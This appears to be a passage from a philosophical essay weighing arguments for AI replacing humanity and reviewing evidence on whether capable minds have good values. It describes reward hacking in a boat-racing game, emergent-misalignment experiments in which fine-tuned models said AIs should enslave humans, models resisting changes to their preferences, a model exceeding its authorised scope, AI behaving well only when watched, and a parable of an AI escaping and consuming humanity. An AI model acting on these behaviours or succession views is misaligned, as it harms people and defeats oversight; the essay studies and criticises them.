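Google's co-founder Larry Page held a similar view. According to an October 2025 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" and thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", according to the *New York Times*. He meant someone who unfairly favours his own species.

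Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent scientist to defend succession, in which humans hand the future over to AI. He helped found reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, and received the Turing Award in 2025. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a University of Toronto conference in June 2023 that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. The next month, in a talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for succession and not fear it.

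In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He said it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". That is a large condition, and he did not say who would judge whether it had been met.

In May 2026 an advocate of faster AI development who calls himself Lumpenspace defended the replacement of humans by AI in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He put the chance that AI would leave no biological humans at about 30 per cent, probably within two generations. He preferred the word "superseded" and was content with this outcome because monkeys share little of what he values about humanity.

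Lumpenspace denied Shapira's suggestion that he must think greater intelligence leads to morality, so he was not making the superior-judgement argument. He said he did not know what morality a superintelligence would have, only that "it will not have boring goals", and he therefore expected no paperclip maximiser. But people find paperclips boring because they can get bored, and a machine may not be able to. He also said that as minds become more intelligent, they increasingly aim to gain more intelligence. A mind with that goal might find the Earth most useful as material for computers. A goal can also be fascinating without being good, just as many wars fascinated the generals who planned them.

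The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold such views, but that these people occupy "stations of great influence". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that the views might spread whether or not they are true, because the risks of AI are painful to think about and it is a relief to believe that being replaced would be heroic or inevitable. This explanation gives people who find the idea attractive a reason to check their thinking, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

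### Whether evolution justifies replacement

Sutton explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

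He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable, and described it as one of the great stages of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things it designs instead of copying.

The fourth step is questionable, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. But even if all four steps are true, they only describe what will happen. Everyone will die one day, and that doesn't make it acceptable to kill anyone. If succession were inevitable, nobody could have a duty to prevent it, but Sutton says it could turn out well or badly. So people could still have a duty to try to make it turn out well, and an AI could still do wrong in the way it took over.

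Evolutionary history doesn't show that smarter forms of life always replace others, or that they deserve to. Bacteria have outlasted countless smarter species and still live inside humans. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular environment. If a virus killed every human, it would have beaten us in that sense, but it wouldn't follow that the virus ought to have won.

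Patel agreed with Sutton's four steps but pointed out that if a future generation of humans were Nazis, we would not want to hand them power just because they came later. Sutton replied that people who think the world is in a bad state, as he does, will be more open to change. A bad state of affairs can get worse, so Patel was right to answer that someone in Russia in the 1900s who thought the tsar was ruling badly should still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

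Sutton also said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". This would rule out most of the takeovers that worry people. Moravec was less consistent. He told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" as evolution is, but also that the free market would give everyone a choice, since they could decide whether to buy a house-cleaning robot. But people who buy a cleaning robot have not agreed to human extinction, and those who never bought one would disappear too.

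### Whether the successors' lives would be better

A more serious case for replacement starts from impartiality. If a being can be happy or miserable, it seems unfair to care less about it because it runs on silicon. Perhaps machines could live much longer, happier and richer lives than people, and there could be far more of them. If so, someone who cared equally about all minds might prefer a future that belonged to machines.

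This argument depends on the successors being conscious, because otherwise nobody would enjoy the better lives, and on their lives being worth living. Intelligence guarantees neither. Moravec thought engineers could program a robot to act conscious and claim to be conscious, and he asked how anyone could then prove it wasn't. That uncertainty might be a good reason to treat the robot kindly, but it is a poor reason to let it replace us, because if the robot isn't conscious, we will have given up the only minds that we know can enjoy anything.

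In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the welfare of all minds, including minds with nothing like human values. They also think humanity should build a superintelligence someday, but they doubt that one built in a hurry would necessarily be conscious. Even if it were, they don't expect it to want a universe full of flourishing minds, because most possible minds do not value the flourishing of others.

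They include a parable that Soares wrote in 2023 about an engineer who finds it reassuring that a superintelligence would have complex goals. The machine escapes, burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the result is extremely complex, but nobody is watching. The machine never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make room for more shows. The parable is also an answer to Lumpenspace, because an outcome can be varied and still be worth nothing to anyone.

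Nobody knows whether the forecast is right, and Christiano argued that an AI that learned from human writing might pick up some concern for other minds. But impartial people don't need to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares to agree with them about waiting. By the rough estimate given earlier, a superintelligence that began to expand into space a year later would lose about one part in 5 billion of the matter within its reach, and one that began a century later would lose about one part in 50 million. If a century of research improved the odds of a good successor by even one percentage point, waiting would be well worthwhile, provided that humanity was likely to survive until then.

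But if the successors were certain to be conscious and happy, would they be justified in killing us? The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, or about 21 million watts for each of its 8 billion people. If a digital mind as happy as a person needed 100 watts, about the power of a human body, that sunlight could support some 210,000 happy minds for every person now alive. Someone who counted only total happiness would then have to favour replacing us.

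But the successors could already have the rest of the Sun's light. The Earth's share would increase their total by less than one part in 2 billion, and they would have to kill everyone to get it. The same reasoning would allow a large, cheerful family to kill a smaller, gloomier one for its house. Most people think this would be wrong even if it increased total happiness. So impartial concern is a good reason to create happy successors, if anyone can, but only a very strict utilitarian would treat it as a reason to get rid of the people already here.

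### Whether intelligence confers a right to decide

Perhaps a greater mind is entitled to decide what happens to lesser ones simply because it is greater. Sutton has asked why an AI that becomes smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful if it can. The *Wall Street Journal* essay describes the judgement behind such views as a version of "might makes right".

Better judgement doesn't usually give someone the right to overrule other people. A surgeon may know much more than a patient about whether an operation is wise, but she still needs the patient's consent. A brilliant investor isn't entitled to take a neighbour's savings, even to invest them better than the neighbour would.

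If greater intelligence gave a mind the right to decide what happens to lesser ones, humans could do whatever they liked to animals. A man would be entitled to torture a pig for fun because he is more intelligent than the pig. Even most people who eat meat do not believe this. The superintelligence would also lose its own right to decide as soon as something smarter came along.

A defender could say that a being's rights depend on passing a certain level of intelligence, not on being the most intelligent. Perhaps any being that can reflect on its life and make plans has a full right to live it, while a pig does not. This avoids the conclusion that a slightly smarter being may do what it likes with less intelligent ones. But humans are above that level, so the superintelligence would have no right to override them.

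Sutton thinks humans claim too much. He told Patel that we should avoid "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first, and asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the whole future. He is right that arriving first does not entitle humans to the galaxies, but people can have a right not to be killed without having a right to control the future.

### Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

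The English philosopher Bernard Williams addressed the charge of speciesism in a late essay, "The Human Prejudice", long before Page's remark making the same charge became known. Grau (2016) explains and defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Critics of speciesism often say that people who favour humans must believe that humans are more important than other creatures. Williams answered that humans need only be more important *to us*. He thought nothing could be important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one.

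The critics usually want to replace "human" with some other property, such as rationality or the ability to feel. Williams asked why those properties should matter more. If they matter because people care about them, people care about human beings too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing rational creatures, then the critic is imagining that the universe itself favors such creatures.

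Williams then imagined aliens, smarter and better than us, who arrive on Earth and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices or removed us. He suspected that some of his opponents would have to help the aliens. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their own species, much as a small nation might resist a larger one that wanted to absorb it. He ended by saying that there are "many things to loathe about human beings", but that their sense of belonging together as a species is not one of them.

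The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could use race in the same way, as a loyalty that needs no further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists have tended to offer false justifications, such as claims about intelligence, while people who help someone "because it's a human being" usually offer no further justification and don't seem to need one. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that loyalty to humans is good. In *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, a philosophy lecturer asks which group loyalties are acceptable, and why partiality to one's own kind shouldn't need a justification when other kinds do.

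The notes also dispute the claim that all such properties have the same standing. It seems reasonable for ethics to start from the claim that suffering is bad, and it's much less obvious that being human is good in itself. If this is right, people can resist Williams's aliens without appealing to loyalty. They can say the aliens would be killing creatures who want to live, which would be just as wrong if the victims belonged to another species.

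Loyalty to one's own kind is also a limited argument against a superintelligence. It may justify humans in defending themselves, but it gives the machine no reason to hold back, since the machine is not human. If such loyalty is admirable, the machine could even appeal to loyalty to other machines. An argument that the machine would be wrong to abandon humans needs a duty that includes more than its own kind.

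### Harming and not helping

Suppose the superintelligence kills nobody but goes away, leaving the Earth and the Sun as they were, and never answers another question. Many people think harming is worse than failing to help. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this with two cases in 1967. In the first, a doctor has a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, while five others need a fifth each. The doctor may give it to the five and let the one die. In the second, she may not kill a healthy person to save five others with his organs, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

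On this view, a superintelligence with important work elsewhere might be allowed to leave but not to use up the Earth. Leaving could even be admirable. If it could save a thousand inhabited worlds or cure diseases on this one, but not both, its choice would resemble that of the doctor with the drug.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die matters less than it seems. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head, and drowns while Jones watches. Jones kills nobody, yet he seems just as bad as Smith. He could easily have lifted the child out, so only letting him die is no excuse.

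Peter Singer generalized this in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), arguing that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer added that distance makes no moral difference. On that view, a superintelligence that moved to another star would still have the duty to help as long as it could do so from there.

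It is hard to think of anyone to whom Singer's principle would apply more clearly than a superintelligence, because caring for people would take such a tiny part of the resources it could have. The usual objection is that the principle is too demanding, since a person who gave to every good cause would have little left. A superintelligence that cured every human disease would hardly notice the resources it had used. Kant's prosperous man, who takes nothing from others but won't help them, has more of an excuse than a superintelligence would, because his wealth is limited.

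Not everyone accepts that people would have a *right* to this help. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that she was dying and that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand on her forehead could save her. She thought it would be indecent of him to refuse if he had only to walk across the room, but not unjust, because she would still have no right to his touch.

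Thomson's distinction helps here because "entitled" can mean two things. A superintelligence might be entitled to leave in the sense that nobody could justly force it to stay and work for them, yet still be wrong to go. A sick person it could have cured in a second could fairly call it callous, even if it owed them nothing.

### Reliance, and debts to one's makers

Leaving is harder to excuse once people have come to depend on the superintelligence. A swimmer who sets out to rescue someone can't turn back halfway and say that he never had a duty to begin, because other people on the beach held back from helping when he set out.

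An invented example shows how a generous machine could do this kind of harm. Suppose people's welfare is 4 a year without the machine and 10 a year under its care. After thirty years it leaves, and welfare falls to 1 because nobody remembers how to run the hospitals or grow enough food. Total welfare over the sixty years is 30 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 330, compared with 60 × 4 = 240 if the machine had never existed, so it has done more good than harm overall. But people living in the last thirty years are worse off by 3 a year, and their grandparents' comfort does not make up for that. The machine could avoid this by giving plenty of warning and teaching people to manage without it, which would be far less demanding than staying forever.

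People sometimes feel that a superintelligence would also owe humanity something for making it. This is doubtful if the debt works like a loan, because nobody can agree to a loan before existing. In a 1979 essay on what grown children owe their parents, Jane English argued that they owe nothing as repayment for past sacrifices, and that their duties come from their current friendship with their parents. A superintelligence and its makers might have no such friendship.

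Gratitude is more promising, but it usually depends on why the benefactor acted. If a company built the machine to make money and kept a switch ready to turn it off, the machine might have little to be grateful for. It could even have a complaint, if it was conscious and its makers had treated it badly. Most of the 8 billion people on Earth had no part in building it, so they would deserve neither gratitude nor blame. Anything the machine owed them would have to come from duties that do not depend on who made it.

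Sutton compares AIs to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison supports letting an AI leave one day, since grown children are free to move out. But they aren't free to kill their parents, and many people would think badly of a son who ignored his dying mother. Patel draws a different lesson from the comparison, which is that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to bring them up to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

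### Humans who serve ants

If a superintelligence stayed to help, would it have to do what people asked? In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans whose job is to do what ants want, as judged by the ants themselves. He tells the story in seven short memoirs, each describing a different version of the job.

In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do these tasks well and nothing else, so when a disease destroys the colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The anteaters eat some of the ants before being speared. Nobody could have warned the ants about this, because ants can't understand what an anteater farm is.

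Other versions are safer but less useful. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many colonies. In another, the humans may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not develop a drug, and the colonies collapse anyway.

Conitzer wants to show how hard it would be to give sensible instructions to a mind that far above ours. He takes no position on whether such a mind ought to serve anyone. But the memoirs also suggest why a wiser being might be right to refuse some requests. Ants that could make demands would ask for more bridges and dead anteaters. Humans who cared about the ants would sometimes have to stop spearing anteaters and study fungus instead, which the ants might regard as neglect.

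This reason for refusing depends on the ants' good, so it doesn't justify ignoring them. In the third memoir, the humans use their spare time to learn to identify the fungus, but still do only their old tasks. The colonies die, and the narrator observes that with fewer bridges to build "we found ourselves with much more time". The humans disobeyed no instruction, but if they could have found a cure, they failed the ants far more seriously than someone who refused to build a bridge.

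There may also be an upper limit to what a superintelligence owes humans. In the sixth memoir, human laboratories cover Mars and spread across the galaxy, all to protect ants on a single planet. That seems an absurd use of so many lives. A superintelligence with a life of its own could presumably refuse to devote all of it to us and still owe us a cure it could produce in an afternoon.

The comparison fails at an important point, because people can understand much more than ants can. In the last memoir, a council of humans has given up talking to the ants and tries to deduce what they would want if they understood physics. It decides that some ants would like to travel in spaceships at nearly the speed of light. A superintelligence that thought people were asking for the wrong thing could usually tell them, at least partly explain why, and let them answer.

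## 2025 and 2026: evidence on whether more capable minds have better values

A superintelligence might have a duty to help people and still not want to. Many people accept that a superintelligence with bad values could exist, as the orthogonality thesis says, but expect the one that companies build to be kind. They claim only that intelligence tends to bring good values, which is more modest than the superior-judgement argument. Researchers now have evidence about this claim from machines as well as people.

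### A machine that has to learn its own goal

One argument for the modest claim starts from how hard it is to specify a goal exactly. If a company tells its machine to make as many paperclips as possible, Petersen asks in *Superintelligence as superethical*, do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips? No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

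Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by seeking coherence, which means making its beliefs and aims fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. He is responding to the objection that any standard for correcting a final goal would itself be the real goal, while without a standard the machine would only be changing its goal at random. People seem to learn final goals this way. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he has worked out more exactly what to want. We could say instead that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is too vague to have guided him.

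From there the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that seeks coherence has to make its plans fit with those of its future selves. Otherwise it is at war with itself, like someone who books a painful operation for a Tuesday knowing that on Tuesday she will try to escape.
2. Software can copy itself and split, so the machine will see no sharp line between its own future self and another program that carries on its work.
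3. The same is true looking backwards. Its designers began the work it is carrying on, so what they wanted helps to settle what its goal is. It would guess that they wanted paperclips people could use.
4. It will see no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's either, so it looks for a goal that fits with everyone's.
5. Forming one's goals by reconciling everyone's is ethical reasoning, or close to it, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at it.

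Step 4 is the hardest to believe. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm can understand exactly what they wanted, and why, and still become a dentist. Similarly, the machine would use its designers' wishes to fill in its goal only if it already wanted to do what they meant.

Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough for good values, because a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible seems conceivable. He also relies on the machine's beliefs about personal identity. But Caligula could come to believe that no deep fact separates him from his victims and still want them to suffer. He might become less concerned about himself instead of more concerned about them.

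Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He makes an exception for simple goals. If designers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to learn, and he says "we would still be in serious trouble".

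### Values that come with knowledge

Railton hypothesizes that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. Researchers can test this, because if he is right, training a capable machine to be wicked should make it noticeably worse at other things.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for a closer connection between intelligence and values. A living thing can't consider everything, so evolution gave it values that pick out what deserves attention. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks every intelligent agent needs such filters. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and the world outside the board offers far more possibilities, so a machine that judged every possible plan only by how many paperclips it would yield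 would never finish.

Heylighen says language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid this problem by continuing a text as people would probably continue it. They learn this from billions of human documents, and they pick up the writers' sense of what matters along with the facts. If someone gives a model the words "Killing innocent people is", it will very likely add something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design an efficient paperclip factory, Heylighen says there is zero probability that it will suggest using human flesh as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

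Heylighen is right that a useful mind needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but that filter need not be humane. Chess programs can't examine 10<sup>88</sup> games either, and they beat every human player by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win. A burglar notices the open window and ignores the roses. Human writing includes the burglar's point of view, so a model that learns from human writing learns that point of view too. Heylighen grants that a model can still do harm, for instance when a malicious user gets past its safeguards, so even on his account its good values need protection.

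### Clever people and kind people

In 2013 the psychologist Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined other researchers' data from 48 samples of people. They found no consistent relation between intelligence and any of the "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

That result fits poorly with both beliefs. It also weakens Railton's evidence from psychopaths, because if a lack of moral feeling damaged intelligence in general, people with psychopathic traits should consistently score lower. Their difficulties may be narrower, perhaps in learning from punishment. Most studies of these traits also rely on questionnaires, and a clever manipulator may know which answers to avoid.

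Intelligence seems to help people cooperate. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andris Sofianos reported in 2019 that groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly for money. But cooperating earned those players more in the long run, and the researchers traced much of the difference in cooperation to the less intelligent players' mistakes in carrying out a strategy. This is evidence that intelligence helps people see when cooperation benefits them. A superintelligence that no longer needed anything from humans would not have that reason to cooperate with them.

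Our treatment of animals is a better guide to what a mind does with power over creatures that can't retaliate. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many live in cramped conditions that few people would defend if they saw them. Most people who eat chicken know that chickens can suffer, so ignorance doesn't explain this. Intelligence has made things worse in one way, since it took skilled breeders and engineers to design birds that grow so fast and sheds that hold so many.

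More intelligent people may be slightly kinder to animals. A 2007 study by Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 people born in Britain in 1970. An IQ 15 points higher at age ten was associated with 38 per cent higher odds of being vegetarian at thirty, or 20 per cent higher after adjusting for sex, class and education. But only 4.5 per cent of the group were vegetarian, so most of the more intelligent people still ate meat. If more intelligent people are kinder to animals, the tendency is weak, and it appears in a species whose members nearly all have some natural sympathy.

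### Training for almost any reward

Machines can show what happens to a mind that starts without such sympathy. Dung points out that programmers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose.

His examples include programs that score highly while doing something pointless. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average and never finished the race. Further practice could make it better at circling, but nothing in the training would have made racing its goal.

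Dung allows for some exceptions. A reward can be so rare that a system never learns to earn it. More importantly, nobody knows whether training could produce a superintelligence's wide range of real-world abilities no matter which reward it used. Perhaps only some rewards would work, in which case high ability would limit the system's possible goals. Dung is also unsure how far the argument applies to systems trained in other ways, and language models learn most of what they know by predicting text before reinforcement learning begins.

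A system's goal can also differ from what it was rewarded for. Dung thinks the reward function determines a system's goal, if a system has a goal whenever it reliably behaves as though it does. But a program rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a course might have learned only to go right. That would be no more reassuring, because it would show that designers can fail to give a machine the goal they chose.

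### Models trained to write insecure code

An experiment on language models comes closer to testing whether capability protects good values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 narrow examples. None of the examples concerned ethics or humanity. Each was a request for help with computer code, followed by code with a security hole that the answer did not mention.

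They then asked the new model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On the questions they selected for their main test, the original GPT-4o gave practically no seriously harmful answers. The new model gave them about 20 per cent of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the figure was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model.

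The researchers also trained control models to find out what had caused this. According to the account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code when the request explained that it was for teaching. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the security holes were enough to cause it. The effect seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant secretly harming someone who had asked for help.

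OpenAI's researchers found the same effect without fine-tuning on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good or bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The models trained on good advice stayed well behaved, but one trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples were not simply undoing that training.

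Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, using a tool that breaks it into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They identified the ten that most strongly controlled harmful answers. The most effective, which they called a "toxic persona", is most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on bad advice about cars apparently made the model answer as a bad character would, whatever the subject.

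Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such characters come from. They studied four models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps practice at answering like a villain changes how a model answers everyone, while reading about villains only teaches it what they are like.

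The explanation is not settled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes such accounts for depending on researchers' subjective interpretations of a model's internal activity. It instead examines whether the original model already treated the harmful examples and the later harmful answers as similar. If so, the spread of bad behaviour would be less surprising.

Each of these explanations weakens Heylighen's argument. The models learned ordinary decency from human writing, but they also learned villainy, and a few thousand examples were enough to bring it out. The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been trained on insecure code and completely suppressed its harmful answers by training it on about 200 harmless examples. A model's values at this level seem to depend much more on its latest training than on how capable it is.

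Railton's prediction has slightly more support. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the originals and with models fine-tuned on secure code. When researchers prompted the models to take on many different characters, the insecure-code models' internal activity varied in fewer ways than the others'. They may therefore have lost some of their ability to tell characters apart, which is the sort of damage Railton would expect. But an agent can be poor at imagining other people and still plan well, and Wang and colleagues found harmful models that answered coherently. To confirm Railton's hypothesis, researchers would have to show that models made harmful in this way also become much worse at predicting events or solving problems.

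### What models say they prefer

Those experiments deliberately gave models bad values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the values models have without such treatment. They asked 23 models to choose between two events at a time, drawn from a list of 500 possible events that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because models often give different answers to the same question.

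They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Since the answers vary, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better such a formula predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

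Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, had more coherent preferences. Circular preferences turned up less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models. Preferences also became more alike as models grew, even between models from different developers.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converge because developers train them on much the same text. That could make the models agree whether or not their values are right, so their agreement is not good evidence that intelligent minds converge on moral truth. Some of the preferences were also objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, which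 resembles goal preservation, but they were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, although a few capable models were exceptions.

A mind can be coherent and still have very bad aims, as the earlier example of reversed preferences showed. The important question is whether these figures measure values at all. A critic who reran part of the experiment found that the wording made a large difference. In the original version, the model chose which of two pieces of news it would prefer, for example that some Americans or some Japanese people had been saved from a fatal illness. The critic added that the people in the other option would die. With that addition, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about 1.7 American lives, compared with 6.2 in the critic's run of the original wording. The lead researcher replied that the two questions describe different situations, but agreed that the models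 do not have a single utility function.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar weaknesses in surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. Researchers who use these surveys assume that the answers reveal something stable about the model and that its views on a few issues predict its views on others. The paper's tests cast doubt on both assumptions.

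A more basic doubt is whether the preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which models were given writing tasks, such as a persuasive essay or a grant summary, and were told that good work would bring about a certain outcome. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of three models judged the writing.

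None of the seven models reliably wrote better for the outcomes it preferred. *Do LLMs have desires*, a summary by the researchers, adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing over a prompt with nothing at stake. Telling the models to try harder did improve it, so they had not simply reached their limit. Some outcomes did affect them. They tended to refuse or write worse when success would supposedly fund something terrible, such as a weapon aimed at an ethnic group.

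These results make the objectionable preferences less alarming, but they are equally a reason not to take a model's kind answers as proof that it cares. A person who really wanted to save 1,000 lives would probably put more effort into the essay. The results also suggest that the aversion to doing harm, which developers deliberately train into models, affects conduct more than the preferences that emerged on their own.

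### Moral judgement in larger models

Some evidence does favour the modest claim. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Larger models made choices closer to people's, and models that reasoned at length before answering came closer still. But the improvement with size was slow, and a substantial gain would require a model many times larger.

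A model can match what most people choose without choosing rightly, and the match may only show that it is good at predicting people. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested something closer to firmness of judgement by putting misleading pressure on nine models to change correct answers. On factual questions, more capable models resisted better, with a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving way (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). On moral questions, the correlation was close to zero (+0.03), and the models gave way 37 per cent of the time on average.

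All nine models got only about half of the moral questions right, hardly better than guessing, so the questions were evidently hard or open to dispute. Still, the results show that capability can make a model firmer about facts without making it firmer about morals. Both experiments measure moral judgement, which an agent can have without being motivated to act on it.

### What developers reported in 2026

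Companies test how their newest models behave when they can take actions as well as answer questions, and the results reported in September 2026 were mixed. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and rated the model's misalignment risk as "low".

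OpenAI's decision counts against the idea that models become trustworthy simply by becoming more capable. It doesn't show that the model was malicious. A model that does something nobody asked for may be trying to do a good job, but its users still have reason not to trust it with more work.

Anthropic's rating is limited evidence that its model has good values, because a company can also judge a model's risk to be low if the model could do little damage or if safeguards would catch harmful behaviour. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. The two companies used different tests, so their findings don't show which model had better values. But both companies train their models to behave well, and they would have little need to do so if good behaviour came with capability.

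### Why a superintelligence could be different

This training makes even favourable results hard to interpret. Suppose a company's largest model behaves better than its smallest. The company probably spent far more on teaching the large one to behave, since more people would use it and it could do more harm. To separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, researchers would have to train models of very different sizes with the same data and the same safety training, then test what they do when they stand to gain by doing harm.

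Good behaviour in tests also becomes less informative as models improve. A machine with bad aims would have reason to behave well whenever it thought someone was watching, and a cleverer machine is better at noticing when it is being watched. The researchers who tested whether preferences act as incentives didn't think their models were quite sophisticated enough to deceive them this way, but added that "we're getting there". A superintelligence could presumably recognise almost any test humans designed.

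People and present-day models also face consequences for behaving badly, which a superintelligence might not. Other people can punish a person, and a company can retrain or withdraw a model. Some of the good conduct we see may depend on these consequences, just as the players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated because it benefited them. Nobody has observed a mind far more capable than everyone around it and with nothing to fear from them, except perhaps humans among animals.

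The discouraging results are also inconclusive. Researchers made models give harmful answers by training them on harmful examples, and a careful developer would avoid such training. Future systems may also learn in ways that make their values harder to change. Perhaps moral insight that changes what a mind wants appears only at a level of capability that no person or machine has reached. The experiments can't rule this out, but they give no particular reason to expect it.

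Even a strong tendency for more capable minds to have good values might not keep people safe. Suppose companies build ten superintelligences, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of having good values. The chance that all ten do is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one doesn't is about 40 per cent. The good ones might restrain any bad ones. But if all ten were trained in similar ways, their values would probably be good or bad together, so if one were bad, there might be no good ones to restrain it.

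### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, proposed in August 2025 that developers build something like a mother's instincts into AI. He told a conference in Las Vegas that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear the sound of its crying and wants it to flourish.

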